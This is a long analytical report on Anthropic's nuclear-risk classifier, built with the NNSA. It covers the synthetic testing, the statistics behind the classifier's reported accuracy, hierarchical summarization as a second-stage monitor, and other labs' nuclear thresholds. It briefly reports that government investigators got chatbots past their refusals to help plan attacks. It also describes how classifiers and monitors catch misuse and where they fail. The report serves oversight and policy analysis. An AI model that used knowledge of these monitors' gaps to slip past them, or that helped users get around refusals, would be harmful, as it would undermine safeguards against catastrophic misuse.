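On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a nuclear classifier with the NNSA and DOE's national laboratories. A classifier is an AI system that sorts content into categories, and this one labels nuclear conversations as "concerning" or "benign". Anthropic had already started running it on some conversations with Claude.

The classifier applies some of the NNSA's knowledge to conversations that only Anthropic can see. Anthropic said the hardest part of building it came from the limits on what each side could show the other, not from the technical work.

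### From risk indicators to a classifier

The NNSA's list of risk indicators separates possible weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team. Neither organization has published it.

The NNSA could share indicators more easily than answers because an indicator can describe a worrying conversation without explaining how to build a weapon. The list of indicators is still sensitive, since it shows which subjects the government considers important, and anyone who read it would know what to avoid saying. That is a good reason to keep the list private, but outside experts then can't check whether anything is missing.

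The list of indicators may also be out of date. NNSA staff based it on their own attempts to get dangerous help from the Claude models of 2024 and early 2025, and people who want help from a much stronger model may ask for different things. The NNSA could revise the list as models improve, but Anthropic hasn't said whether the agency does.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a real-time classifier, which they compared to an email spam filter. A spam filter typically scores each message and moves it to the junk folder if the score is above a threshold. The nuclear classifier also produces scores, so if Anthropic lowers the threshold, it will catch more concerning conversations but also flag more harmless ones. A published detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

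Anthropic hasn't described the model behind the classifier. It could be a language model given the indicators as written instructions, or a smaller model that Anthropic trained on labelled examples. The first would be easier to update, because Anthropic could add a new indicator to the instructions in minutes, while a trained classifier would need new examples and more training. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, but Anthropic mentions only the testing.

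### Testing it on invented conversations

The obvious way to test such a tool is to take real conversations, have experts label them, and see whether the classifier agrees. Anthropic didn't want to give its users' conversations to a government agency, and the NNSA couldn't give Anthropic a set of classified questions. They used synthetic data instead, meaning text that someone generates for the purpose. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 others, a number that a spokesperson gave to FedScoop. The two sides then worked in a cycle:

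1. Anthropic ran the prompts, each with an expected label of concerning or benign, through the classifier.
2. It sent the results to the NNSA.
3. NNSA staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
4. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to their comments and ran the test again.

The NNSA's check let Anthropic benefit from secret knowledge without seeing it. A cleared specialist might notice that a question that looked like reactor coursework was more relevant to weapons, and could tell Anthropic that the label was wrong without explaining why. One correction reveals very little, but a few hundred could begin to show where the government draws the line, so the NNSA presumably avoided subjects where even the label "concerning" would confirm a secret. If it did, the classifier may be weakest on some of the most sensitive subjects.

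The test prompts and the indicators also came from the same source. A good score shows that the classifier applies the NNSA's idea of a worrying conversation fairly consistently, but invented prompts can't show whether people who really want a nuclear weapon talk to a chatbot that way.

Repeating the cycle creates another difficulty, because when developers adjust a system after seeing its mistakes on certain prompts, it will usually do better on those prompts than on new ones. Testers normally hold some prompts back until the end for this reason. Anthropic called its results preliminary and didn't say whether they came from held-back prompts.

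### What the published figures imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and that 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. The classifier labelled the other 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts as benign. Axios at first described these errors as harmless conversations labelled harmful, but later corrected its story. The distinction matters because missing a concerning prompt lets a possible weapon-maker go unnoticed, while flagging a benign one puts an innocent user under suspicion.

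Anthropic didn't say how many prompts of each kind it used, but simple arithmetic on its percentages gives an estimate. All the errors were missed concerning prompts. If *c* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.052 × *c* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

and *c* is about 0.73. In a test of 300 prompts, the results would have been roughly these:

| | Flagged as concerning | Labelled benign | Total |
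|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

(Anthropic's percentages fit a slightly larger test better, such as 12 misses among 316 prompts, but this hardly changes what follows.)

The finding of no false positives probably rests on about 81 benign prompts, too few to show that false positives are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of benign prompts would still make no mistakes on 81 of them about one time in twenty. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the test is therefore consistent with any false positive rate from zero to about 3.6 per cent. The same reasoning puts the detection rate roughly between 91 and 97 per cent. Both ranges assume that the test prompts were representative of real use, which they were not. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic data consisted of clear examples, while real conversations were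 "more complex and surprising".

The accuracy figure, which Anthropic rounded to 96 per cent for its announcement, is the least informative of the three because accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but the proportion among real users must be tiny. If one conversation in 100,000 were a misuse attempt, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999 per cent accurate.

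### Why a flag needs a second look

The rarity of misuse also makes a flag less likely to be correct. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Both rates are invented. Among 100,000 conversations, the classifier would flag on average 0.948 real attempts and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

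In general, if *b* is the share of conversations that are misuse attempts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *b* at one in 100,000 and *d* at 94.8 per cent, the result depends almost entirely on *f*:

| False positive rate | False flags per 100,000 conversations | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
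| 3.6% | 3,600 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,060 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1 in 2 |

Anthropic would need to test the classifier on about 300,000 benign prompts without a single false positive to show that the false positive rate was as low as 0.001 per cent.

This calculation probably underestimates the classifier, because it applies one false positive rate to every conversation. The benign test prompts were about nuclear subjects, and a tool that sometimes mistakes reactor physics for weapons work is unlikely to flag a recipe or a cover letter. If one conversation in 1,000 is about anything nuclear (also an invented number), and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones among these and nothing else, then 100,000 conversations would produce about one false flag for each true one. If it wrongly flags 3.6 per cent of them,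 about one flag in five would be correct. The classifier could therefore be nearly useless or rather good, depending on how often it flags conversations unrelated to nuclear subjects, and Anthropic has published no figure for those.

Even in the favourable case, half the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. Anthropic could not reasonably close accounts or call the police on a flag alone, so each flag needs a second check, by software or a person. In a two-stage system, the first classifier only has to reduce the number of cases for the second check. Suppose the second check keeps 95 per cent of the true cases and 1 per cent of the false ones. With 1,000 false flags for each misuse attempt, it would leave about ten false flags and 0.9 true ones, and a person could read all of them. The detection rate would fall from 94.8 to 90 per cent because the second check would miss some true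 cases.

Anthropic also uses this design in its filter against jailbreaks, which its paper *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes. An earlier version of the filter more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in human red-teaming but needed 50 per cent more computing power. In the newer version, a classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first classifier can raise false alarms fairly often because each one only triggers a second check, which the user never notices.

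### Hierarchical summarization

Anthropic's second look at nuclear conversations has included hierarchical summarization, a method its staff first developed to monitor "computer use", a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the method. A language model first summarizes each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a few hundred. The summary records what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. The model can then read hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and write a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions, so that a human reviewer can check the model's inferences against the original text.

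Reading many interactions together helps because some are ambiguous on their own. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores one interaction at a time can't distinguish the two, but a summary of several hundred clicks can show the difference.

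Sumers and colleagues also asked the model to report obvious harm that its instructions didn't list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. That is encouraging for nuclear monitoring, where a fixed list of indicators is bound to be incomplete.

Sumers and colleagues tested the method's first-level summaries fairly carefully. Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96 per cent accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98 per cent complete enough. The overall reports were harder to assess because they contain broader inferences. Reviewers who found a report worrying read the interactions it cited and a random sample of prompts, and found the reports highly reliable. All of these results concerned computer use. Sumers and colleagues said Anthropic was extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological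 and nuclear risks, but they had no results for those yet.

Anthropic's reviewers also can't settle some nuclear cases on their own. They can tell from the context that a user is writing a novel or following the news. But if the user appears to be an engineer with an unusual technical problem, a reviewer may need to know whether the problem matters for weapons, and experts at the NNSA and its laboratories are best placed to judge that. Anthropic would have to show them a customer's conversation, and they might not be able to explain their answer. The test avoided sharing customers' conversations by using synthetic prompts, but such prompts can't resolve an individual case. Anthropic hasn't said how it handles these cases.

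### The classifier on real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it described it as an experimental addition to its safeguards that was monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic, but it didn't say what percentage. The share matters a great deal because the classifier can only flag conversations it scans. If it scanned 10 per cent of conversations (an invented figure), its chance of catching a single concerning one would be at most 9.5 per cent. If someone had 20 such conversations, the classifier would flag at least one about 86 per cent of the time, assuming that Anthropic picked conversations at random and each was equally recognisable. If Anthropic instead monitored every conversation from 10 per cent of users, the classifier would probably catch such a person within that group but would miss anyone outside it.

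The classifier soon produced false positives. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic didn't specify the events, but they were presumably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. After hierarchical summarization put these conversations in context, the system correctly identified them as harmless.

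In the same announcement, Anthropic had said the test result suggested that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The Middle East conversations were about current events, so they don't strictly contradict this, but they show that a set of invented prompts can easily omit a whole category of harmless conversation. They also show that the rate of false positives varies. A war or a weapon test prompts many people to ask about nuclear weapons in the same week, and the number of false flags will rise just when governments are most anxious about a real one. Anthropic needs enough review capacity to handle those weeks.

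Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting the false positives. But it didn't say how many conversations the classifier flagged, how many of those a second check cleared, or whether that check also cleared any that were truly concerning.

There is less evidence of correct flags. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know that the classifier was running, gave Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This was a better test than the synthetic one because the testers hadn't written their prompts with the classifier in mind and the prompts arrived among ordinary conversations. It confirms that the classifier worked in real use. But Anthropic didn't report how many of the testers' prompts it missed, and people whose job is to write alarming prompts may be easier to spot than someone who wants to stay unnoticed.

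Anthropic gave this as an example of the classifier's success and named no case involving a real user. Misuse may have been too rare to appear in a few months of partial monitoring, or Anthropic may have kept a case confidential. The early results for computer use were similar. Apart from the activity of known red-teamers, the worst behaviour that Sumers and colleagues found was a small amount of advertising spam.

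Almost everything known about the classifier's performance comes from Anthropic, which built it and benefits commercially and politically if it works. The NNSA's check of the labels partly guards against an overly generous test, but the NNSA worked on the classifier too. It is also unclear whether NNSA staff have seen any results from real conversations, since Anthropic designed the test so that it wouldn't have to share user data.

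### Monitoring, blocking and refusal

Press reports didn't always make clear what happens when the classifier flags a conversation. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) described a tool that "can block" concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". The example is almost certainly wrong, because Anthropic gives nuclear energy as a benign subject. The word "block" is also doubtful, because Anthropic's announcement described building the tools "needed to monitor for" the risk and didn't mention stopping replies.

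Three different safeguards can apply to a nuclear conversation:

| Safeguard | How it works | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Claude declines to answer because of its training | A reply that says no |
| Blocking | A separate classifier stops a request or a reply | An error or an interrupted answer |
| Monitoring | A classifier flags the conversation for review | Nothing at first; perhaps a warning or a ban later |

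Anthropic introduced its blocking classifiers before it announced the nuclear monitor. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on protections that it describes as narrowly focused on preventing the model from helping with certain tasks in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons development. A later Anthropic risk report lists "real-time classifier guards" and "offline monitoring" as separate measures, but that passage is about chemical and biological weapons.

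Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes an option between monitoring and blocking, called "response steering". In response to a classifier's finding, the system can add instructions mid-conversation so that Claude answers more carefully. The nuclear classifier works in real time, so Anthropic could use it for steering or blocking, but it hasn't said that it does either.

The main weakness of monitoring is that it can come too late. If a reviewer reads a flagged conversation the next day, Claude may have already given a harmful answer. Monitoring is more effective against a long effort, because a weapon programme needs many answers and Anthropic can close the account after the first few. It can also reveal that someone is trying to build a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf's objection in Gault's article, that Claude may have no nuclear secrets to reveal, applies mainly to blocking, because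 a person who asks a chatbot for help with a bomb may be worth knowing about even if the answers are useless.

False positives do more harm when a classifier blocks requests than when it only flags them, because a harmless user who is blocked loses the answer, while one who is flagged will probably never find out. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* advises software developers to have their programs detect blocked requests and resend them to Sonnet 4, an older model with different safety measures. It also asks developers to report requests that the filter blocked by mistake, which Anthropic can learn from. Users don't report a monitor's mistakes, so Anthropic learns of them only if its own reviewers find them.

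Running an uncertain classifier as a monitor first therefore makes sense. Anthropic can see which harmless conversations it flags, correct it, and consider blocking only when the errors have become rare. A blocking filter would have blocked the Middle East conversations, for example, even though people were only discussing a war they had read about in the news.

### Since August 2025

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a newer detection rate, a false positive rate from real conversations or the share of traffic that the classifier covers. In a later post about working with DOE on scientific research, Anthropic listed the "co-development of a nuclear risk classifier" among its past projects with the department. This suggests that the two sides were no longer actively improving the classifier together, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has switched it off.

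In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model that its *System Card* (2026) credits with better mathematical and scientific reasoning than earlier models. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in risky fields "such as biology and cybersecurity". That wording could include nuclear weapons but does not confirm that the safeguards cover them. The 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts that the classifier missed are more worrying with a stronger model, because each missed conversation could give the user more help.

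Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported in July that Anthropic was also recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm. Analysts who know the subject could review flagged conversations much better than general staff, but without a clearance and a reason to see Restricted Data, they would still be relying on public knowledge.

The best later evidence about real misuse is indirect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas include biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. The company selected the most notable and novel cases, and an attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon would surely have been notable. There may have been no such attempt, or the classifier may have missed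 it. Anthropic may also have found one and told only the government, since it shares intelligence with the authorities when it considers this appropriate.

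## What other AI developers do about nuclear risk

Anthropic's nuclear classifier covers only conversations with Claude. Someone whose account Anthropic closes can open one with another company, so the classifier's value depends partly on what other developers do. Several of them publish safety policies that require stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls these requirements "if-then" commitments. Such a policy commits a developer to act on nuclear risk only if one of its thresholds covers nuclear weapons.

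### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used to grade nuclear risk on the same scale as chemical and biological risk. To test its 2024 model o1, it recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects, screened for experience in industry and government. It taught them to use a scale from low to critical and gave them a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse. By contrast, outsiders don't know how many people took part in the NNSA's tests of Claude or which version of the model they used. But if any of OpenAI's specialists had once held a clearance and recognised a correct answer, they would still have risked disclosing Restricted Data by confirming it to the company.

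By April 2025 OpenAI had dropped its scale for nuclear risk. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds called High and Critical for three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficient safeguards, and for a model that reaches Critical it requires safeguards during development too. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are only a "research category", with no thresholds. OpenAI promises to study the threat, work on ways to measure it, and publish summaries where feasible.

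OpenAI defines the nuclear part of this category as the ability to make it possible, or much quicker, for someone to develop or gain "access to a nuclear threat while remaining undetected". "Access" is broad enough to include theft, and the condition about detection matches Allison and Herzog's description of a race between those hiding a weapons programme and those trying to find it. If a model had this ability, OpenAI would consider stronger safeguards in consultation with the US government. But it doesn't specify how much help a model would have to give to meet the definition, so its staff would have to decide case by case when to start that consultation.

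A risk must meet five criteria before OpenAI will track it, and the company drew these partly from Meta's safety framework:

- There is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
- Testers can measure the relevant capability.
- The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The same people could not already do it, on that scale or at that cost, with existing tools.
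- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI doesn't say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails to meet. A nuclear explosion in a city would clearly be severe and irreversible, and a terrorist group with a working bomb would be something new. The plausibility of the risk is debatable because fissile material is so hard to get. But the criterion it most likely fails is measurability, because a company can't grade the most important answers without Restricted Data.

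A year later, OpenAI came close to confirming this in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). This second document, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It includes nuclear weapons in one of its four risk categories, but says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". OpenAI therefore builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It promises to keep researching nuclear threats and to ask "national security stakeholders" how best to assess them.

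OpenAI's document sorts models into three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. A model reaches the middle tier when it gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches the top tier when it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat without human intervention. A new kind of nuclear weapon might count as a new threat in the top tier, although OpenAI's example is biological. A model that helped novices with an old nuclear bomb design would not reach even the middle tier, because that tier covers only biological and chemical threats.

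OpenAI justifies having no threshold for nuclear risk by citing the secrecy of the information and the difficulty of getting material and equipment. The difficulty of getting material is a fair reason to spend less effort on nuclear risk than on biological risk. But secrecy is a poor reason to have no threshold. It makes the risk harder for OpenAI to measure without making it any smaller, which is a good reason to ask the NNSA for help.

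Without a nuclear threshold, OpenAI also can't apply to nuclear risk a precaution it has sometimes taken, which is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. A company that can't test nuclear capabilities properly can rarely rule them out, so the same precaution might put every new model over a nuclear threshold. That may be one reason why OpenAI hasn't set one.

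Risk thresholds can lead a developer to pause work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work related to its new model Astra because the model might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. The company could respond in the same way to alarming nuclear results, but its published rules don't require it to. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, so its treatment of nuclear risk may change.

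### Anthropic's narrower thresholds

Anthropic appears to have made a similar change. An earlier version of its policy set thresholds for all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the names of its current thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, refer only to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an updated threshold for "novel biological and chemical weapons" among the changes to the policy.

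Anthropic's testing of its safeguards has the same focus. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

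Anthropic hoped this work would help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors with large teams". States are also the most likely to use AI in a serious nuclear weapons programme, so the nuclear classifier seems to need this kind of testing at least as much. Anthropic may test it separately. But readers of the policy can no longer easily tell what Anthropic would do if a model became good at designing nuclear weapons.

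| Developer and policy | Threshold for nuclear help | Who assesses it | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at the time of o1 (2024) | Yes, on a shared CBRN scale | Nine outside specialists | An outline of the test |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No; a research category | OpenAI, possibly with partners | Summaries "where feasible" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | None specific to nuclear weapons | OpenAI, with advice from national security bodies | Its reasons for the approach |
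| Anthropic, earlier policy | Yes, as part of CBRN | The NNSA | The existence of the partnership, but no results |
| Anthropic, documents from mid-2026 | Apparently not | The NNSA, at least until early 2026 | No nuclear results |

A written policy also doesn't prove that a chatbot will refuse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. All four gave usable help with planning non-nuclear attacks, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The four companies replied that their products had improved since the tests. Anthropic also objected that GAO hadn't measured how much the models helped, because it made no comparison with planning done without a model.

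Anthropic's objection is sound, and MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials to compare the chatbots. Still, investigators with less than 12 hours got past safeguards after the chatbots had refused their requests. Companies may guard nuclear subjects more strictly, but GAO's tests can't show whether they do.

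### Whether others have copied the classifier

When Anthropic announced its classifier in August 2025, it planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and hoped that other developers would adopt similar safeguards. The forum's members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse*.

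Anthropic can easily explain the method to other companies, in which a company invents test conversations and government specialists check the labels. But it presumably can't share the NNSA's risk indicators without the agency's permission. Without them, another company's classifier would reflect only what its own staff believe is dangerous. The NNSA could solve this by giving several companies the same list of indicators, which its staff wrote so that a company could hold it. The agency would still need to take time to check each company's results.

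There is little sign that any developer besides Anthropic has built a nuclear classifier. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's work, but named no other developer with one. It also described classifiers as a way to "flag keywords", a cruder method than Anthropic's. OpenAI uses classifiers, automated detection and human review to monitor its models in general. It could probably add nuclear indicators without much difficulty, but it hasn't said in its nuclear policy that it has done so.

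The same policy doesn't name the NNSA, but the "national security stakeholders" whom OpenAI consults could well include the agency. On this evidence, Anthropic is the only developer publicly known to have let the NNSA test its models or to have built a classifier with the agency. Others may have done so privately, as a company might have good reasons to keep classified tests quiet.

### The Frontier Model Forum and civil nuclear security

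The Frontier Model Forum has its own programme on nuclear risk. *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes the programme's aim as helping AI developers reach a shared understanding of nuclear and radiological threats, and of how to test models and reduce the risk. The forum publishes material only after experts have reviewed it, because a paper on how AI could help someone create a nuclear threat might itself help them do so. Its published work may therefore cover only part of what its members have discussed.

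That published work is mostly about civil nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. It comes from the forum's collaboration with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. The two held online meetings in July and October 2025, and another meeting and a panel discussion in December. Two documents followed: a report by the center's researchers, Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, and the forum's update of 30 January 2026.

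Both focus on the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear device and on sabotage that releases large amounts of radiation. The choice was partly practical. The forum's experts pointed out that developers could make little progress on weapon design without classified information but could discuss plant security without it. They also considered access to material, rather than knowledge, the main obstacle for a terrorist group.

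The earlier formula for the added probability of a weapon shows why theft matters. In the same hypothetical example, a terrorist group's chance *m* of getting enough material is one in a thousand and its chance *q* of turning it into a weapon is 10 per cent, so its overall chance is *m* × *q* = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. AI could raise this in three ways:

| Effect of AI | Calculation | Added probability |
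|---|---|---|
| Raises *q* by half | 0.001 × 0.15 − 0.0001 | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) |
| Raises *m* by half | 0.0015 × 0.10 − 0.0001 | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) |
| Raises both by half | 0.0015 × 0.15 − 0.0001 | 0.000125 (1 in 8,000) |

Help with theft is therefore as dangerous as help with construction if each raises the group's chances by the same proportion, and the two together increase the danger by more than the sum of their separate effects. A developer that only looks for questions about weapon design would miss questions about theft. The NNSA's indicators might also miss them, since they can resemble questions about any guarded industrial site.

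The experts in Vienna worried most about AI's ability to combine scattered facts. Case Lackner and Kara explain that regulators, courts and planning authorities publish more about civil nuclear plants than most people could read and understand. A model could pick out the relevant parts and perhaps work out what officials had removed. DOE has the same concern about compilations of public facts, but these facts come from many countries, so no single office can decide what to withhold.

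Some of the experts were less worried, because older software could also sift through large amounts of data and they were unsure how much the newest models add. The highest-risk facilities are also hard to attack from a distance, since an attacker would probably need to get inside. The experts gave these opinions in meetings, and nobody tested a model.

Developers could test some of this, and the forum wants them to design tests that need no sensitive or classified information. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues have shown that such tests are possible. Their participants only planned how to obtain and smuggle nuclear material, so specialists could grade the plans without using Restricted Data.

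The forum also recommends that developers work with governments and civil society on realistic threat scenarios, and share more information with nuclear security experts. Case Lackner and Kara propose regular informal meetings where neither side's comments are attributed. They advise nuclear regulators and operators to plan for attackers who use AI, for example by reconsidering what they publish, strengthening their computer security and training staff to recognise deception.

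The researchers conclude that the work will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community. This conclusion suits the AI industry, whose forum paid for the workshops, although the researchers describe their work as independent. It is also largely right, because a strong fence and well-trained guards protect a plant whichever model an attacker has used, while a developer's filter protects only against misuse of that developer's model. But a developer can change a filter in days, and a nuclear plant may need years to change its defences, so developers shouldn't treat better plant security as a substitute for filters.

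Neither document covers a state that produces its own fissile material and so doesn't need to steal it from a civil plant, and neither do OpenAI's tiers. The NNSA's classified tests could cover that case if the agency's specialists ask the questions a foreign weapon designer would ask.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Developers can monitor only the conversations that pass through computers they control, so they can't see how someone uses an open-weight model that they have downloaded and run privately. Case Lackner and Kara add that malicious users can easily disable such a model's safeguards. They also see a lasting risk that some developers will fail to include adequate safeguards, whether from haste, ignorance or malice.

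The Frontier Model Forum suggests removing certain information from models, a safeguard that might still work after someone downloads a model. One way to do this is to filter the text on which models train. Users can't switch off this knowledge filtering as easily as a refusal, because the model never learned the missing material. The forum calls the effectiveness of knowledge filtering an open research question.

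Filtering training data is harder with nuclear weapons, for two reasons. First, the developer has to know which public documents matter, and DOE avoids identifying them; it still withholds the bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment. Second, a capable model might work out missing facts from the physics it learned. A state could also train the model further on its own documents, so filtering is more promising against small groups.

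Safeguards on a company's own servers can withhold a closed model's help with nuclear weapons only until an open-weight model reaches the same level of nuclear ability. A lag of one year (an invented figure) would matter little to a state whose weapons programme takes ten, but it could matter more to a group that already had nuclear material and feared discovery. Comparing models on mathematics or programming gives only a rough idea of the lag, since two models with similar scores may have learned very different amounts about nuclear engineering.

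The lag gives governments time to prepare. If the NNSA finds that a closed model gives dangerous answers, it has some warning of what downloadable models may be able to do later. It could use that time to advise nuclear operators or watch for purchases of particular equipment. Testing Claude can therefore still be useful even if Anthropic can't stop Claude's users from getting the answers.

Closed models have gaps too if only some developers take part. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and four have perfect filters. Someone who tries all five will still get an answer from the fifth. The companies could reduce this problem by warning each other about suspicious users, but innocent people's privacy would suffer if one company wrongly flagged them and the others closed their accounts as a result.

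Foreign developers have no duty to the NNSA and may not want an American weapons agency to examine their products. The agency might not want to give them its indicators either, because a list of what the US government finds worrying would interest a foreign weapons programme. The NNSA can test foreign open-weight models without permission, but it can't make a foreign company fix them. The forum members that BABL AI names are all American, so the forum doesn't solve this problem.

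The talks in Vienna suggest another approach, in which developers and regulators from different countries discuss how to protect nuclear plants without exchanging weapon secrets. Governments that disagree about much else share an interest in keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Such talks would do less to prevent AI from helping states build nuclear weapons, since some of those governments might want one themselves.

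Laws can bind a foreign company that wants to sell in a large market. OpenAI, an American company, published its second framework partly to comply with European rules. But it evidently believes it can satisfy both California and the European Union with tiers that contain no specific nuclear threshold. The federal Executive Order 14409 calls only for voluntary cooperation from developers and bases its threshold on cyber capabilities. A developer can follow all of these rules without having a nuclear weapons expert examine its model.

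## AI companies as suppliers to the nuclear weapons laboratories

Companies that try to keep their AI models from helping the public build nuclear weapons are becoming suppliers to the laboratories that design these weapons for the United States. OpenAI's safety policy has no threshold for nuclear weapons, yet scientists at Los Alamos use one of its models for weapons research on a classified computer. Anthropic built a nuclear classifier with the NNSA and has supplied Claude to the Livermore laboratory.

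### OpenAI at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install o1, or another of its reasoning models, at Los Alamos, according to its *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer. The model would run on Venado, a supercomputer shared by researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Most of the uses OpenAI listed, such as treating disease and protecting the electricity grid, had nothing to do with weapons.

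OpenAI described the nuclear work as "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide". It called this use "highly consequential" and promised that its researchers with security clearances would carefully review use cases and advise on AI safety. It also expected the agreement to lead to joint safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* suggested that the nuclear part might be controversial, although OpenAI had described it in terms few people would object to.

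Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* recounts that in May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos was already preparing to move Venado to a classified network, and an associate director attributed the speed of the move to the pace of innovation in AI. By the end of August, o3, a newer model than o1, was running on that network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said researchers would use Venado for work such as studying how plutonium ages and ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats. The plutonium research bears directly on the stockpile, because the United States no longer explodes weapons to test them and has to know whether old plutonium parts will still work.

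Staff at Los Alamos described the work more bluntly to Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory for Vox in January 2026. (Vox's publisher has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.) Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, said that scientists use Venado to simulate how a weapon with a particular fault would behave. Mike Lang, the director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could help make parts of the arsenal safer to handle and "cheaper to manufacture".

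These uses go beyond what OpenAI announced. Keeping a weapon reliable might count as "securing" it on a generous reading, but making it cheaper doesn't obviously reduce the risk of nuclear war. Lang was describing possibilities, though, and didn't claim that the model had already helped to change a weapon.

The scientists evidently like the model. Grider was surprised by how quickly people "became dependent on it", and a later headline from Los Alamos National Laboratory reports increased use on Venado of "super intelligence models", the term that Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use for AI. But heavy use is weak evidence of value, because people can come to depend on a tool before anyone has checked how often its errors mislead them.

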